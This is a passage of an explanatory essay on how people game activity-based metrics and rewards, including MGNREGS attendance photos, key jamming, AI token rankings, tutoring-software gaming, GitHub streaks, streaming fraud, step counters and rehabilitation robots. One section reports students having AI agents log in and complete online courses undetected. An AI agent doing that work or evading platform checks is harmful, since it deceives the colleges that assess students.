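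Faking was also easier for nurses than for teachers. A nurse's false exemption took one line in a register, while a teacher had to gather eight children twice, five hours apart, to fake a day's teaching. A teacher who did this had already given up most of the day, and Duflo and colleagues think teaching took little extra effort once a teacher was at school. By the comparison in the previous section, faking therefore saved the teacher almost nothing.

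### Two photographs a day across rural India

India's national rural employment guarantee scheme, MGNREGS, later adopted a similar rule on a far larger scale. Under the scheme, rural people had a legal right to work and were paid according to how much of a task they completed. According to the Ministry of Rural Development's *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, nearly all worksites have had to record attendance through a phone app, NMMS, since January 2023. The app requires a site supervisor to take two time-stamped, location-tagged photographs of the workers each day.

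On 8 July 2025, the ministry told the states that people were misusing the app. It listed seven problems, which Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* sets out:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- old photographs in place of live ones
- recorded numbers of workers that did not match the number on site
- records of workers' gender that did not match
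- the same photograph on several attendance rolls
- different workers in the morning and afternoon photographs
- no afternoon photograph at all

The app was supposed to prevent the last of these. If the afternoon photograph was missing, the app would not record attendance the next day. Users got round this by uninstalling and reinstalling the app.

An old photograph of a work crew is a simulated signal. A missing afternoon photograph is harder to interpret, because the workers may have left at noon or the supervisor may have had no phone signal. According to The Telegraph's *Government admits NREGA attendance misuse, orders manual photo verification*, the ministry wrote that misuse had occurred "in several instances" and might lead to misuse of public funds. The letter is good evidence that these practices occurred, but it is poor evidence of their scale, since neither newspaper gives figures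 for how common each one was or how much money was lost.

Six weeks later, the ministry told parliament that the app had significantly improved attendance management and that 95 percent of attendance in the current financial year had gone through NMMS. It did not mention the misuse. The 95 percent figure measures how widely supervisors use the app, so a false photograph raises it as much as a genuine one.

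The Udaipur rule worked partly because someone had to check that each photograph showed at least eight children. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a research and advocacy group, claims that the MGNREGS app would accept a picture of a tree or a blank wall. In *Two Photos or No Pay*, an opinion piece for The Wire, he says there was no way to verify the huge number of images arriving each day. The ministry responded by ordering village councils to check every photograph, and blocks, districts and states to recheck 20, 10 and 5 percent respectively. Buddha notes that it provided no extra staff, and civil society groups told The Telegraph that the checks were not feasible.

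The ministry also tied pay more closely to the photographs. A worker with only one photograph would receive half a day's wage, and a worker with none would receive nothing. Buddha objects that this punishes people who finish the task but whose photographs fail to upload. His objection is hard to dismiss, because the scheme already measured the work itself, and under the new rule a poorer measure could override that one.

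A new employment programme, VB-G RAM G, began in July 2026 and uses the same app. Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance* describes the version that the rural development minister launched in October 2026. The app now compares workers' faces with stored images and checks that the camera is looking at a live person. Software flags repeated or suspicious photographs, and officials withhold wages until someone verifies the photographs. The minister said that attendance does not automatically determine pay, because wages depend on engineers' measurements of the completed work. If the programme works as he described, a false photograph does not increase the amount of work, but it might still give an absent person a share of wages that others earned.

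### Simulated typing

Software that monitors office workers often registers only key presses and mouse movements, so it is much easier to fool than a camera check that requires eight children in the photo. A mouse mover is a device or program that keeps the pointer moving while nobody is at the computer. Key jamming means holding a key down, for example with a weight.

In June 2024, Bloomberg reported that the American bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business. In disclosures to FINRA, which oversees American brokers, the bank said it had reviewed allegations of simulated keyboard activity that created an impression of work. The disclosures record the bank's stated reason for the dismissals, but not how much work the employees had failed to do.

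British police forces, including Durham, Greater Manchester, and Avon and Somerset, have also had key-jamming cases. A misconduct panel's finding is stronger evidence than an employer's disclosure, because the panel examines the evidence and decides on the balance of probabilities. An investigation or suspension shows only that the force suspects misconduct.

Proof that an officer jammed a key does not establish what the officer was doing at the time. A log with the same letter repeated for an hour is strong evidence that nobody was typing, but the officer might have been asleep, or reading a file and keeping the screen from locking. To decide between these, the force needs other evidence, such as phone records, case notes or the amount of work completed. We also cannot tell from such cases how common the practice is, because a repeated letter is easy to spot in a log, and someone with a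 more convincing device may never come to a panel's attention.

### Rankings by AI use

In 2026, employees at Meta and Amazon were ranked by how many AI tokens they used. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, so the count already exists and is easy to collect.

An AI usage count is also easy to raise. An employee can ask a model to reread a large set of files, set several AI agents to work on the same problem or request a long report that nobody will open. This is empty compliance. The employer loses work when an employee jams a key instead of working, but pays for the computing behind needless tokens even if the employee also does a full day's work.

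An employee's story about leaving agents running to climb a ranking is evidence that someone padded the count, but it isn't enough to work out what share of its tokens a company wasted. A very large total isn't enough either, because difficult programming tasks can require many tokens. To measure waste, a company could take a random sample of sessions and check whether anyone used the results. A better test would be to introduce the ranking in some teams but not others, then compare tokens used and work finished. If usage doubled in the ranked teams and finished work stayed the same, most of the extra usage would probably be padding or practice.

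The best argument for rewarding AI usage is that it encourages people to practise. People are often slower with a new tool at first, so someone with a deadline has good reason to stay with the old method, even if the new one would eventually save time. A usage target gives them a reason to get through the slow stage. If the employer wants employees to learn, even a pointless request to a model serves that aim when the employee finds out where the model fails.

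This argument supports a low threshold for a limited period much better than it supports a ranking. Someone who has used a tool regularly for a month has probably learned most of what they would learn by meeting a target. A ranking sets no level of use that counts as enough, and when one person pads their count, colleagues have to use more tokens just to keep their place.

### Whether monitoring improves work

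The wider research on monitoring is much less encouraging than the teacher experiment. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

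The average covers many kinds of monitoring, so it does not contradict the result in Udaipur. Seva Mandir combined its cameras with financial incentives, and its teachers had been missing more than a third of their days. A company that installs tracking software for people who already turn up and do their work has far less to gain.

Monitoring may encourage people to break rules. Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, surveyed employees and found more rule-breaking among those who were monitored. The survey cannot show which came first, since employers may monitor most closely where they already have problems. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which only some people were monitored, and those people were more likely to cheat. They argue that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated.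 Behaviour in a short experimental task may differ from behaviour over years in a job, but the result gives employers a reason to check for new kinds of cheating after they install a tracker.

Trackers also fail honest workers, including some who use India's attendance app. In The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA*, Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India describe about 30 people who spent five hours at a worksite in Karnataka waiting for the app to recognise them. It registered only one of them in nearly 45 minutes of attempts. In Telangana, the app repeatedly failed to recognise a worker standing in front of it, then recognised him after he put talcum powder on his face. Field accounts from Andhra Pradesh suggest that 30 to 40 percent of workers could not register their attendance properly. These reports come from critics of the app and local media, so the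 percentage is not a measured national error rate.

Kuruva and Buddha also report that the app could accept a video of a worker's face as proof of attendance. If so, it was marking some absent workers as present while failing to record others who had come to work. In one village, about 150 workers lost their recorded attendance to app failures, and local officials asked them for a lump sum to restore it.

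The October 2026 version allows exceptions for elderly people, people with disabilities and anyone having technical trouble with a phone. Honest workers clearly need such exceptions, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and the nurses' scheme in Udaipur failed through decisions of this kind.

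## Rewards for time, clicks and streaks in learning software and online services

Pupils have found ways to finish lessons in learning software without learning much from them. They have done so even though the software records their answers as well as their activity, which lets its designers make progress depend on what a pupil appears to know. This seems to give it an advantage over the trackers that employers use.

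### How tutoring software credits progress

A cognitive tutor is a program that takes a pupil through problems step by step, gives hints and immediate feedback, and chooses exercises using a running estimate of the pupil's skills. In 2004, about 5 percent of American middle and high schools used cognitive tutors for algebra or geometry. That year, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, described how pupils misuse them.

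Many cognitive tutors use mastery learning, which means that pupils advance only once they have demonstrated the relevant skills. The tutor estimates each skill from the pupil's first attempts. In an invented example, a tutor starts from a 40 percent chance that a pupil can choose the right scale for a graph. Pupils with this skill get the step right first time 90 percent of the time, and pupils without it 20 percent. A correct first answer then raises the estimate to 75 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to about 8 percent. Real tutors also allow for learning along the way.

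A pupil who is stuck can ask the tutoring software for hints, which become more specific until the last one gives the answer. Some pupils click quickly through every hint and copy the answer from the last. Others enter 1, 2, 3 and so on, or click each checkbox in turn, until the software accepts something. Baker and colleagues call both habits "gaming the system" and distinguish them from cheating, because the pupil uses a loophole without breaking a rule. Both are empty compliance, since the pupil enters the correct answer without working it out.

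These tricks complete a problem but shouldn't earn credit from a tutor that counts only first attempts. A patient pupil can still get through the curriculum without learning it, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the pupil may remember. Teachers also told researchers that they moved pupils on to the next lesson to stop them falling too far behind the class.

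### Twenty seconds at a time

Baker and colleagues studied 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, in five classes at two suburban schools in the north-eastern United States. The pupils spent two lessons using a tutor on scatterplots, with a short test before and a closely matched one afterwards. Two observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before the lesson, and made 563 observations in total, about eight per pupil. To avoid alerting the pupil, the observer used peripheral vision while pretending to look at someone else.

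The tutor worked well for most pupils, and the average score rose from 40 percent on the first test to 71 percent on the second. Gaming took up about 3 percent of the observed time, while chatting about other subjects took up 11 percent. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to scores on the second test, with a correlation of −0.38, compared with −0.19 for off-task chat and −0.08 for inactivity. Scores on the first test predicted scores on the second slightly less well than gaming did, with a correlation of 0.32.

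Wasted time alone doesn't explain why chatting and gaming had different effects on learning. One possible reason is that gaming lets pupils skip the problem, while they still have to solve it after a chat.

These results rest on very few sightings, however. The observers recorded gaming in three percent of 563 observations, or about 17, and they saw 17 different pupils do it, so they probably saw most of these pupils game only once. One sighting in eight observations was enough to place a pupil in the group that gamed more than 10 percent of the time. Random errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, but they leave its true size uncertain.

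Baker explains in *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, that the study was originally meant to examine off-task behaviour rather than gaming in particular, and that a study built around a single hypothesis would not have included gaming at all.

### Whether gaming causes poor learning

The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44 percent on the second test, compared with 78 percent for the 53 pupils the observers never saw gaming. But the eight had averaged 8 percent on the first test and the others 49 percent, so pupils may game because they already don't understand the material.

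To check this, Baker and colleagues looked at the 24 non-gaming pupils who scored no more than 17 percent on the first test, which was the highest score of any frequent gamer. These pupils started at 7 percent, about the same as the frequent gamers, and finished at 68 percent. Low initial knowledge therefore doesn't account for the 24-point gap. But with only eight frequent gamers, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if gaming made no difference. The evidence from the whole sample is firmer. Among pupils with complete records, the correlation was still −0.34 after adjusting for first-test scores and general achievement.

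Adjusting for two test scores cannot make the groups alike in every other way. Baker, Corbett and colleagues note in *Baker Choices in LE Space* that earlier research had linked gaming to various motivations, attitudes and emotional states. A pupil who has given up on mathematics might game more and learn less, even if gaming itself does no harm.

Baker and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data could not distinguish between. Pupils may game on the steps they find hardest, and so miss the practice they most need. Or pupils who game may care about finishing rather than understanding, and so may learn less even when they are not gaming. Lack of interest seems a poor explanation, because frequent gamers spent about as much of their time on other off-task behaviour (15 percent) as pupils who never gamed (14 percent).

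Making gaming impossible should raise scores if pupils who game learn less because they skip practice, but not if gaming is only a marker. Skipping practice probably explains some of the gap, since a pupil who copies an answer loses a chance to work it out, but a correlation in five classrooms cannot show how much.

### Detectors and redesigns

Designers had already tried to make gaming harder. Some tutors delayed each new hint, and others left out the final hint that gives the answer. In 2004, Baker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet conclusively shown the effect of these changes. They also pointed out that the changes would hinder pupils who were not gaming, for example by making them wait for every hint. Only a quarter of the pupils had gamed at all, and earlier studies had found that many pupils with little knowledge use hints productively.

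They therefore favoured software that detects gaming and responds only to the pupils who do it. A detector searches the tutor's log for patterns such as a burst of wrong answers or several hint requests within seconds. A working detector lets researchers study far more pupils than they could watch in person. Baker and Gowda (2010), in *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students' Disengagement*, applied detectors to logs from an urban, a rural and a suburban high school that used the same geometry tutor. According to *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, between 10 and 40 percent of students game at least occasionally across the tutoring systems studied.

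One redesign, Scooter the Tutor, added an animated character that showed displeasure when the software detected gaming. It also set extra exercises on the material the pupil had skipped. Its designers reported that pupils gamed less, and that those who received many extra exercises learned more than gaming pupils usually did. This fits the idea that gaming harms learning partly because pupils miss practice, although the designers did not assign the extra exercises at random. In a video for Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System*, Baker has since recommended similar measures, as well as alerts to teachers and messages that explain why gaming harms learning.

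Stricter supervision of idleness could make gaming more common. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* considers how software could respond to off-task pupils without pushing them into gaming. The 2004 results suggest that such a shift would leave pupils worse off, because a minute spent staring out of the window seems to harm learning less than a minute spent clicking through hints.

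Baker and colleagues also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but they acknowledged that it would reward pupils for trying to learn, "or at least persuading the software you were attempting to learn".

### AI agents that take the course

A pupil who games tutoring software still has to sit at the computer, but an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate websites and other software, can do the coursework without the pupil there. *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, The Indian Express' reprint of an August 2026 New York Times report by Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder, describes students who give an agent an instruction as simple as "log in and complete my quiz". The agent can then play lecture videos, take tests, write papers and discuss the reading with classmates.

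Colleges run many online courses through platforms such as Canvas, Brightspace and Blackboard. A student in a self-paced course may never meet a teacher, so the platform's records are most of the evidence that the student took part. An AI agent can produce nearly all of these records without the student taking part, including logins, time spent, completed videos, quiz scores, submitted papers and forum posts. Requiring more hours would burden only honest students, because an agent can log the extra time, just as a weight on a keyboard key can.

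Agents also weaken the usual remedy of judging results instead of activity. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI can do almost all of the written work the institute sets undergraduates. If so, a paper written at home is little better evidence of learning than a record of time spent.

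It is much less clear how often students use agents this way than whether they can. More than half of American college students took at least one online class last year, but the New York Times report gives no figure for how many handed one to an agent. Much of its evidence comes from teachers who noticed suspicious work. Kathryn Kysar, who teaches at a community college, described students who did terribly on a first punctuation test and soon afterwards submitted excellent writing full of semicolons and dashes. This is good reason to suspect AI-written text, but a student could have pasted that in without an agent. Students often deny cheating, and detection software makes mistakes.

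In one test of its own, the newspaper asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper on a student's behalf, and none refused. Versions that colleges license can impose stricter limits, but students can get around those with a personal email address or a second device.

AI companies have not stopped agents from logging in to the course platforms, and have so far resisted calls to make agents identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes an AI-powered browser, said that either step would put students' privacy and security at risk. That seems a weak objection to a label saying that an agent is operating the account, because the college already knows whose account it is. Platforms can look for clues such as the time spent on a task, but several told the newspaper that they have no fail-safe way to block agents. Blackboard recently bought an app that learns how a student types to confirm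 who did the work. This may catch an agent that enters text all at once, but it cannot show that a student who types out an AI's answer understands it.

Colleges have not settled on one response. Some teachers give poor marks to work they suspect, some ignore the problem and others allow unrestricted use of AI. Kysar now requires in-person midterm and final exams in some of her classes. As with the second test in the tutoring study, clicks recorded during the course cannot raise the exam score. In-person exams also take away some of the flexibility that online courses offer people with jobs and children. Marina Aminy, who runs California Virtual Campus, a provider of online community college courses, suggests offering a classroom exam on several different days.

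The City University of New York tried to reduce the motive to cheat instead. In one online statistics course, students earned part of their participation grade by naming the clearest and "muddiest" idea in each unit and explaining their choice. Ruru Rusmin, an assistant dean, said students had little incentive to cheat because the course encouraged them to admit what they found difficult. An AI agent could still invent a plausible difficulty, and a student with no time for the course would still have a reason to let it do so.

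### GitHub removes a streak counter

Those who reward measured activity rarely find out how much of it would disappear without the reward. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, created a chance to find out when it removed one of its rewards.

Until May 2016, each GitHub profile showed the developer's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with at least one contribution. A contribution could be a saved change to the code, a proposal to merge changes into a project, or a report of a bug or other issue. The counter rewarded developers for reaching this daily threshold, and missing a day reset the current streak to zero, so a developer with a long streak had more to lose from a day off. The only reward was the number on the profile, though employers sometimes look at these profiles when hiring.

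On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used public records to reconstruct the streaks of 433,138 developers before and after that date. They excluded automated accounts and included only developers with at least 100 saved code changes and a known location, which they needed because GitHub counted days in local time.

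Many developers gave up their streaks soon after the change. The share of developers with a streak of at least 20 days fell and did not fully recover, whereas it rebounded after holiday drops. Moldon and colleagues also compared streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those that began in the same weeks of 2017. Of the streaks that reached 14 days, 4.4 percent from 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 percent from 2017. Developers who had streaks of more than 200 days at the time of the change did not react immediately, perhaps because daily work had become a habit.

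Moldon and colleagues looked for token contributions by counting the days on which developers made only one contribution. In streaks of at least 60 days, these were 36 percent of days in the year before the change and 32 percent in the year after. Near the end of these streaks, the share was over 40 percent before the change and about 36 percent after it.

If removing the counter explains the whole difference, the counter had accounted for about 4 days in every 100, or one in nine of the single-contribution days. But GitHub kept a coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile, so some developers may have continued to make token contributions because of it. The people who kept up long streaks without a counter may also have differed from those who did so with one, so part of the fall could come from casual streakers dropping out rather than from individual developers changing their habits.

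A single contribution might correct one comma or contain several days of work. Moldon and colleagues did not examine what the contributions contained, and they say they are speculating when they suggest that streak-saving work was less productive. They have strong evidence that the counter affected the timing of contributions, but weaker evidence that people made trivial ones. Still, we would expect the extra single-contribution days if some developers were contributing just to save a streak.

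The study provides even less evidence about simulated streaks. Developers could create a streak of any length without working every day by editing the dates on saved changes. Moldon and colleagues removed accounts with more than 100 impossible dates, such as dates before GitHub existed, and assumed that other falsification was rare.

Some developers kept streaks to meet goals they had chosen themselves. More than 1,600 people in the sample had copied a project template for coding on 100 days in a row. Many of them abandoned their streaks when the counter disappeared, so removing it probably ended some useful practice too. Others continued without it and stopped soon after day 100, an example of bunching at a self-imposed threshold.

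### Thirty seconds of silence

The music streaming service Spotify counts a play once a track has run for about 30 seconds, and listening longer adds nothing to the count. In March 2014, the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long. The band asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept and promised to spend the royalties on a tour with free admission. Spotify removed the album in late April, after it had reportedly earned about $20,000.

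Short tracks earn much more than long ones over a night of playing. At half a cent per play, a 31-second track on repeat for eight hours earns about 4.65 dollars, while four-minute songs would earn 60 cents. A fan who played the silent album every night for a month would generate about 139 dollars in royalties, many times the price of a subscription.

This is empty compliance, because the tracks played but nobody was listening. Services usually divide a common pool of money according to each artist's share of all plays, so the silent tracks took money from musicians whom other people were listening to. If each subscriber's payment went only to the artists they played, fans could fairly argue that they were paying customers directing their own money to a band they liked.

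### Ten thousand accounts with nobody listening

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) alleges that between 2017 and 2024 Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated programs in place of listeners on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music to play songs he owned. He allegedly opened accounts under invented names and at times had as many as 10,000 active. He often used family plans because they cost less per user.

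In October 2017, Smith emailed himself his calculations. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 streaming accounts, or 1,040 in all. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, so together they could produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent per play, this came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

By these figures, each song played for about 136 seconds if the accounts ran around the clock. Smith could have got more than four times as many plays by skipping to the next song just after the 30-second threshold. The indictment gives no reason why he didn't, but thousands of accounts that always stopped at 31 seconds would have been easy to spot.

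His emails do show him trying to avoid another obvious pattern. The platforms would notice if one unknown song received millions of plays, so in 2018 he wrote that he wanted "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". From about that year, the head of an AI music company supplied him with songs, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names. A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs would come to 20,000 plays each, which is far less conspicuous than a billion plays of one song. The indictment, which describes a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs, wrongly puts the figure at only a couple of plays per song.

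Prosecutors said that in April 2023 Smith's accounts played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million plays through the same plans (Tom's Hardware, *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*, 2026). These figures exclude individual subscriptions and other services, so they do not show that his songs had more plays than hers overall.

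Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). He must also forfeit almost 8.1 million dollars, less than the 10 million or more that the indictment alleged he obtained.

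Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that Smith's lawyers asked for probation, arguing in part that the loss to each artist was negligible. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months and the probation office for 24. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that every fake play had reduced the value of every real one. This is compatible with the lawyers' claim, because if 1 percent of the plays in a pool are fake, every other artist receives 1 percent less, which few would notice on their own statements.

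## Step counts, muscle sensors and neurofeedback

Step counters, rehabilitation robots and neurofeedback systems take their readings from the body, but their sensors register only movement, force or voltage, each of which can have causes other than the activity the rewarder wants.

### Steps without walking

A step counter uses a chip called an accelerometer to measure acceleration many times a second. Each footfall makes the body speed up and slow down slightly, so walking produces a regular series of peaks, usually about two a second. The software counts a step when a peak is large enough and follows the previous one after a plausible interval. Employers and insurers who reward step counts treat them as evidence that the device's owner walked.

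Anything that moves the device in a similar rhythm adds steps too. Torgan, in *Why it's Easy to Fool Your Activity Tracker*, lists clothes dryers, paint shakers, metronomes and bicycle wheels among the sources of false steps. Fortune (2016), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes people who attached their trackers to ceiling fans, power tools and pet dogs to win office fitness competitions. Steps from a ceiling fan are a simulated signal, because nobody walked. A dog wearing a tracker can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, which are real steps but not the employee's.

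In CBS 58's *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system*, an unnamed man says he put his company-issued tracker in a sock and ran it in an unheated dryer for an hour and a half. This gave him 11,000 steps towards incentives that could lower his insurance payments. That is about 122 steps a minute, close to a brisk walk, so a rule that rejected impossibly fast walking would not have caught him.

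Sellers in China offer a device that swings a phone like a pendulum. Cao's *Running for vanity* gives its rate as 7,000 steps an hour, which is also a normal walking pace. According to Sixth Tone, apps from the financial companies Ant Financial and Ping An Insurance reward steps with Starbucks and KFC coupons or charitable donations. Ant Financial's users can also convert steps into trees, and one of the more demanding varieties requires about 850,000 steps, or 85 days at 10,000 steps a day. The device would take about 121 hours to record that many. One buyer wrote in a review that he could finally plant trees without shaking his phone all the time.

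These cases show that faking steps is easy, but not how common it is. Cao mentions unsourced reports of more than 25,000 devices sold in a month, and many buyers may only have wanted to outrank their friends on the messaging app WeChat. The evidence that people use the devices to get cheaper insurance is even weaker. Cult of Mac relies on a tweet that mentioned a phone cradle and Chinese insurance discounts but named no one who had used a cradle to get a discount.

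Software can learn to recognise some faked activity. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *No more cheating your FitBit* describes an experiment in which 14 people tried to fool phone-based trackers, for example by shaking the phone while sitting down. Software trained only on normal activity identified what they were really doing 38 percent of the time. Training it on faked activity as well raised this to 84 percent, and training on one way of cheating helped it recognise others. But the researchers knew which recordings were fake and could retrain the software, up to six times, as people changed their methods, whereas an insurer would have examples only of the methods it had already discovered.

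### Paying people with diabetes to walk

Rewards for steps can still work. *Designing Incentives for Impatient People* (Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 3,192 people in Coimbatore, India, who had diabetes or raised blood sugar. Most received a pedometer and, for 12 weeks, phone credit for walking at least 10,000 steps a day. One comparison group received a pedometer but no payment for steps, and another received neither.

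The simplest contract paid 20 rupees, about 33 US cents, for each day with at least 10,000 steps. Another 1,106 people earned the same daily amount only in weeks when they reached the target on at least four days, or five for some of them. Under the four-day rule, someone who had reached the target on three days that week had earned nothing for them yet, so a fourth day was worth 80 rupees.

People who had pedometers but were not paid reached 10,000 steps on about 30 percent of days. Payment raised that share by 20 percentage points and added about 1,300 steps a day, or 13 minutes of brisk walking.

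The weekly threshold worked as well on average as the simple contract and cost less, because people received nothing for good days in weeks when they fell short. It increased walking by about 3 percentage points among the more impatient participants and reduced it by about the same amount among the others. Aggarwal and colleagues explain this with the example of a worker who needs 10 dollars to make a day's effort worthwhile and gives tomorrow's effort only half the weight of today's. Paying for two days separately costs 20 dollars. A single payment for completing both days need only be 15 dollars, because on the first day the worker counts that day's effort as 10 dollars and the next day's as 5.

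Participants could cheat by reporting a false step count. Most lacked regular internet access, so they entered their steps during an automated call each evening and were paid based on that number. Surveyors visited every two to three weeks to compare the reported numbers with the pedometer. Anyone who had falsely claimed 10,000 steps on more than a quarter of days in a 28-day period lost payments for a week, and the rules called for expulsion if it happened again.

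In the study's appendix, Aggarwal and colleagues report that they suspended 100 of the 2,404 paid participants, or 4.2 percent, and expelled one. But the unpaid group wrongly claimed 10,000 steps on 4.9 percent of days, and the paid groups' rate was less than one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the unpaid group gained nothing from a false claim, the researchers concluded that most such claims were mistakes. People usually reported before midnight, while the pedometer was still counting, and some guessed how much further they would walk.

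That comparison probably understates the temptation to report falsely, since only paid participants risked suspension. It shows that there was little false reporting under regular checks, but not how much there would have been without them.

The estimated effect on walking does not depend on these reports, because the researchers calculated it from the pedometers. Someone could still have lent the pedometer to a more active relative, so the researchers also audited around 1,000 people at random. They found three who had shared their device. All three were in the paid groups, where they made up 0.4 percent of the participants audited. Such an audit is less likely to catch someone who shakes the pedometer at home.

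Two other results suggest that people really walked more. About 40 percent of the effect lasted through the 12 weeks after the payments stopped, when faking steps no longer earned anything. Blood sugar also improved modestly, which faked steps would not cause. Among people who started with higher levels, spot-test readings at the end were 11 to 14 mg/dL lower than in the group without pedometers, which averaged 248. A longer-term measure of blood sugar showed no clear change.

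The trial did not test why so few people cheated. The checks made a false number easy to spot, and the reward was small. Participants already walked about 7,000 steps a day on average, only half an hour's walk short of the target. They had also volunteered for a walking programme and had a medical reason to exercise, so walking was probably less of a burden for them, in the sense of the earlier model, than for someone who only wanted the discount.

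### Robots that wait for a sign of effort

After a stroke or spinal cord injury, some people practise movements with a robot attached to the affected arm or leg. Therapists want patients to make an effort because they think this helps the nervous system relearn the movement, but a weak patient may be unable to finish a movement alone. One solution is triggered assistance, in which the robot helps only after a sensor reading passes a threshold. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes triggers based on force, speed, muscle activity and several other measures.

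Muscle sensors use electromyography (EMG), in which electrodes on the skin pick up the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when they contract. The arm robot MIT-MANUS, for example, could start to help when signals from the shoulder and elbow muscles rose above a set level. The designers treat such a signal as evidence that the patient is trying to move, but it may come from a neighbouring muscle, and sweat or a badly placed electrode can distort it. A force sensor can also give a false reading, since leaning the whole body could register as a push from the arm.

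Even a genuine push shows only that the patient tried at the start. Once the robot takes over, more effort brings no extra help. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer warn that patients may do enough to activate the trigger and then "ride" the robot passively for the rest of the movement. This would be empty compliance, but they give no figures for how often it happens.

Researchers call the broader tendency slacking, which means any fall in a patient's effort, force, energy use or attention during training. In one study, people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60 percent less energy when a robot guided their walking than when therapists did so by hand, though part of this drop may have come from the robot steadying them. In a study that measured force more directly, stroke patients pushed less when a robot could take over a reaching task, and let it do more of the work of lifting the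 arm.

Slacking can be unintentional. The nervous system seems to reduce effort automatically as it adapts to a new physical task, so even a patient who very much wants to recover may let the robot do more of the work.

One remedy is to adjust the help after each movement. A common rule is

$$P_{i+1} = fP_i + ge_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the amount of help during movement $i$, $e_i$ is the patient's error and $g$ sets how strongly the help responds to errors. The number $f$ is called the forgetting factor. If $f$ is 1, a patient who makes no errors keeps the same amount of help indefinitely, even if the robot is doing most of the work.

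Suppose instead that $f$ is 0.9 and the robot is lifting with a force of 20 newtons. After five movements without error, the force falls to about 12 newtons, and the patient has to supply the rest. To keep the force at 20, the patient would have to make errors large enough to add back 2 newtons each time. A passive patient can still get help, but only by moving less accurately. When researchers added a forgetting factor to the robot in the stroke study, patients made more effort and their errors increased only slightly.

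Another method provides help in proportion to muscle activity throughout the movement, so a patient who relaxes gets none. This suits people who can control the right muscles, but it may push the limb the wrong way in someone whose muscles contract in an abnormal pattern. The Lokomat, a robot that assists walking, has used a rule that guides the legs more firmly the less effort it detects. That helps patients who are too weak to move, but it would also give more help to someone who is slacking.

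The idea that slacking slows recovery is still a hypothesis. Two studies of people with long-standing strokes found much greater improvements in walking with therapists than with the Lokomat. This fits the hypothesis, but the two treatments differ in more than the patient's effort. A trial of a hand robot called HWARD suggests otherwise. The robot moved the hand if the patient had not completed the task within a fixed time, so a patient could get help just by waiting. Yet people who received more of this help improved more than those who received less of it and also did unassisted exercises.

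Designers still treat slacking as a problem. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) describes another controller meant to help only when performance falls below an acceptable level.

### Muscle activity in a brain signal

Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their brain activity and rewards them for changing it in a chosen direction. Usually, electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), and software measures the strength of a frequency band, such as theta (4 to 7 cycles a second). A bar on a screen might grow as the signal strengthens, and trainers take this as evidence that the trainee is learning to control the brain activity behind it.

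But scalp electrodes also pick up voltages from muscles and eyes. *Train Your Brain?* explains that facial muscles can affect readings in the faster beta band, while blinks and eye movements can be mistaken for theta activity. One of its participants used facial muscles to raise the signal he was training. Breathing can move the head or the electrodes slightly, adding slow drifts to the signal. Fast, deep breathing also changes brain activity itself by lowering carbon dioxide in the blood, so the resulting signal reflects a change in breathing rather than a new mental skill.

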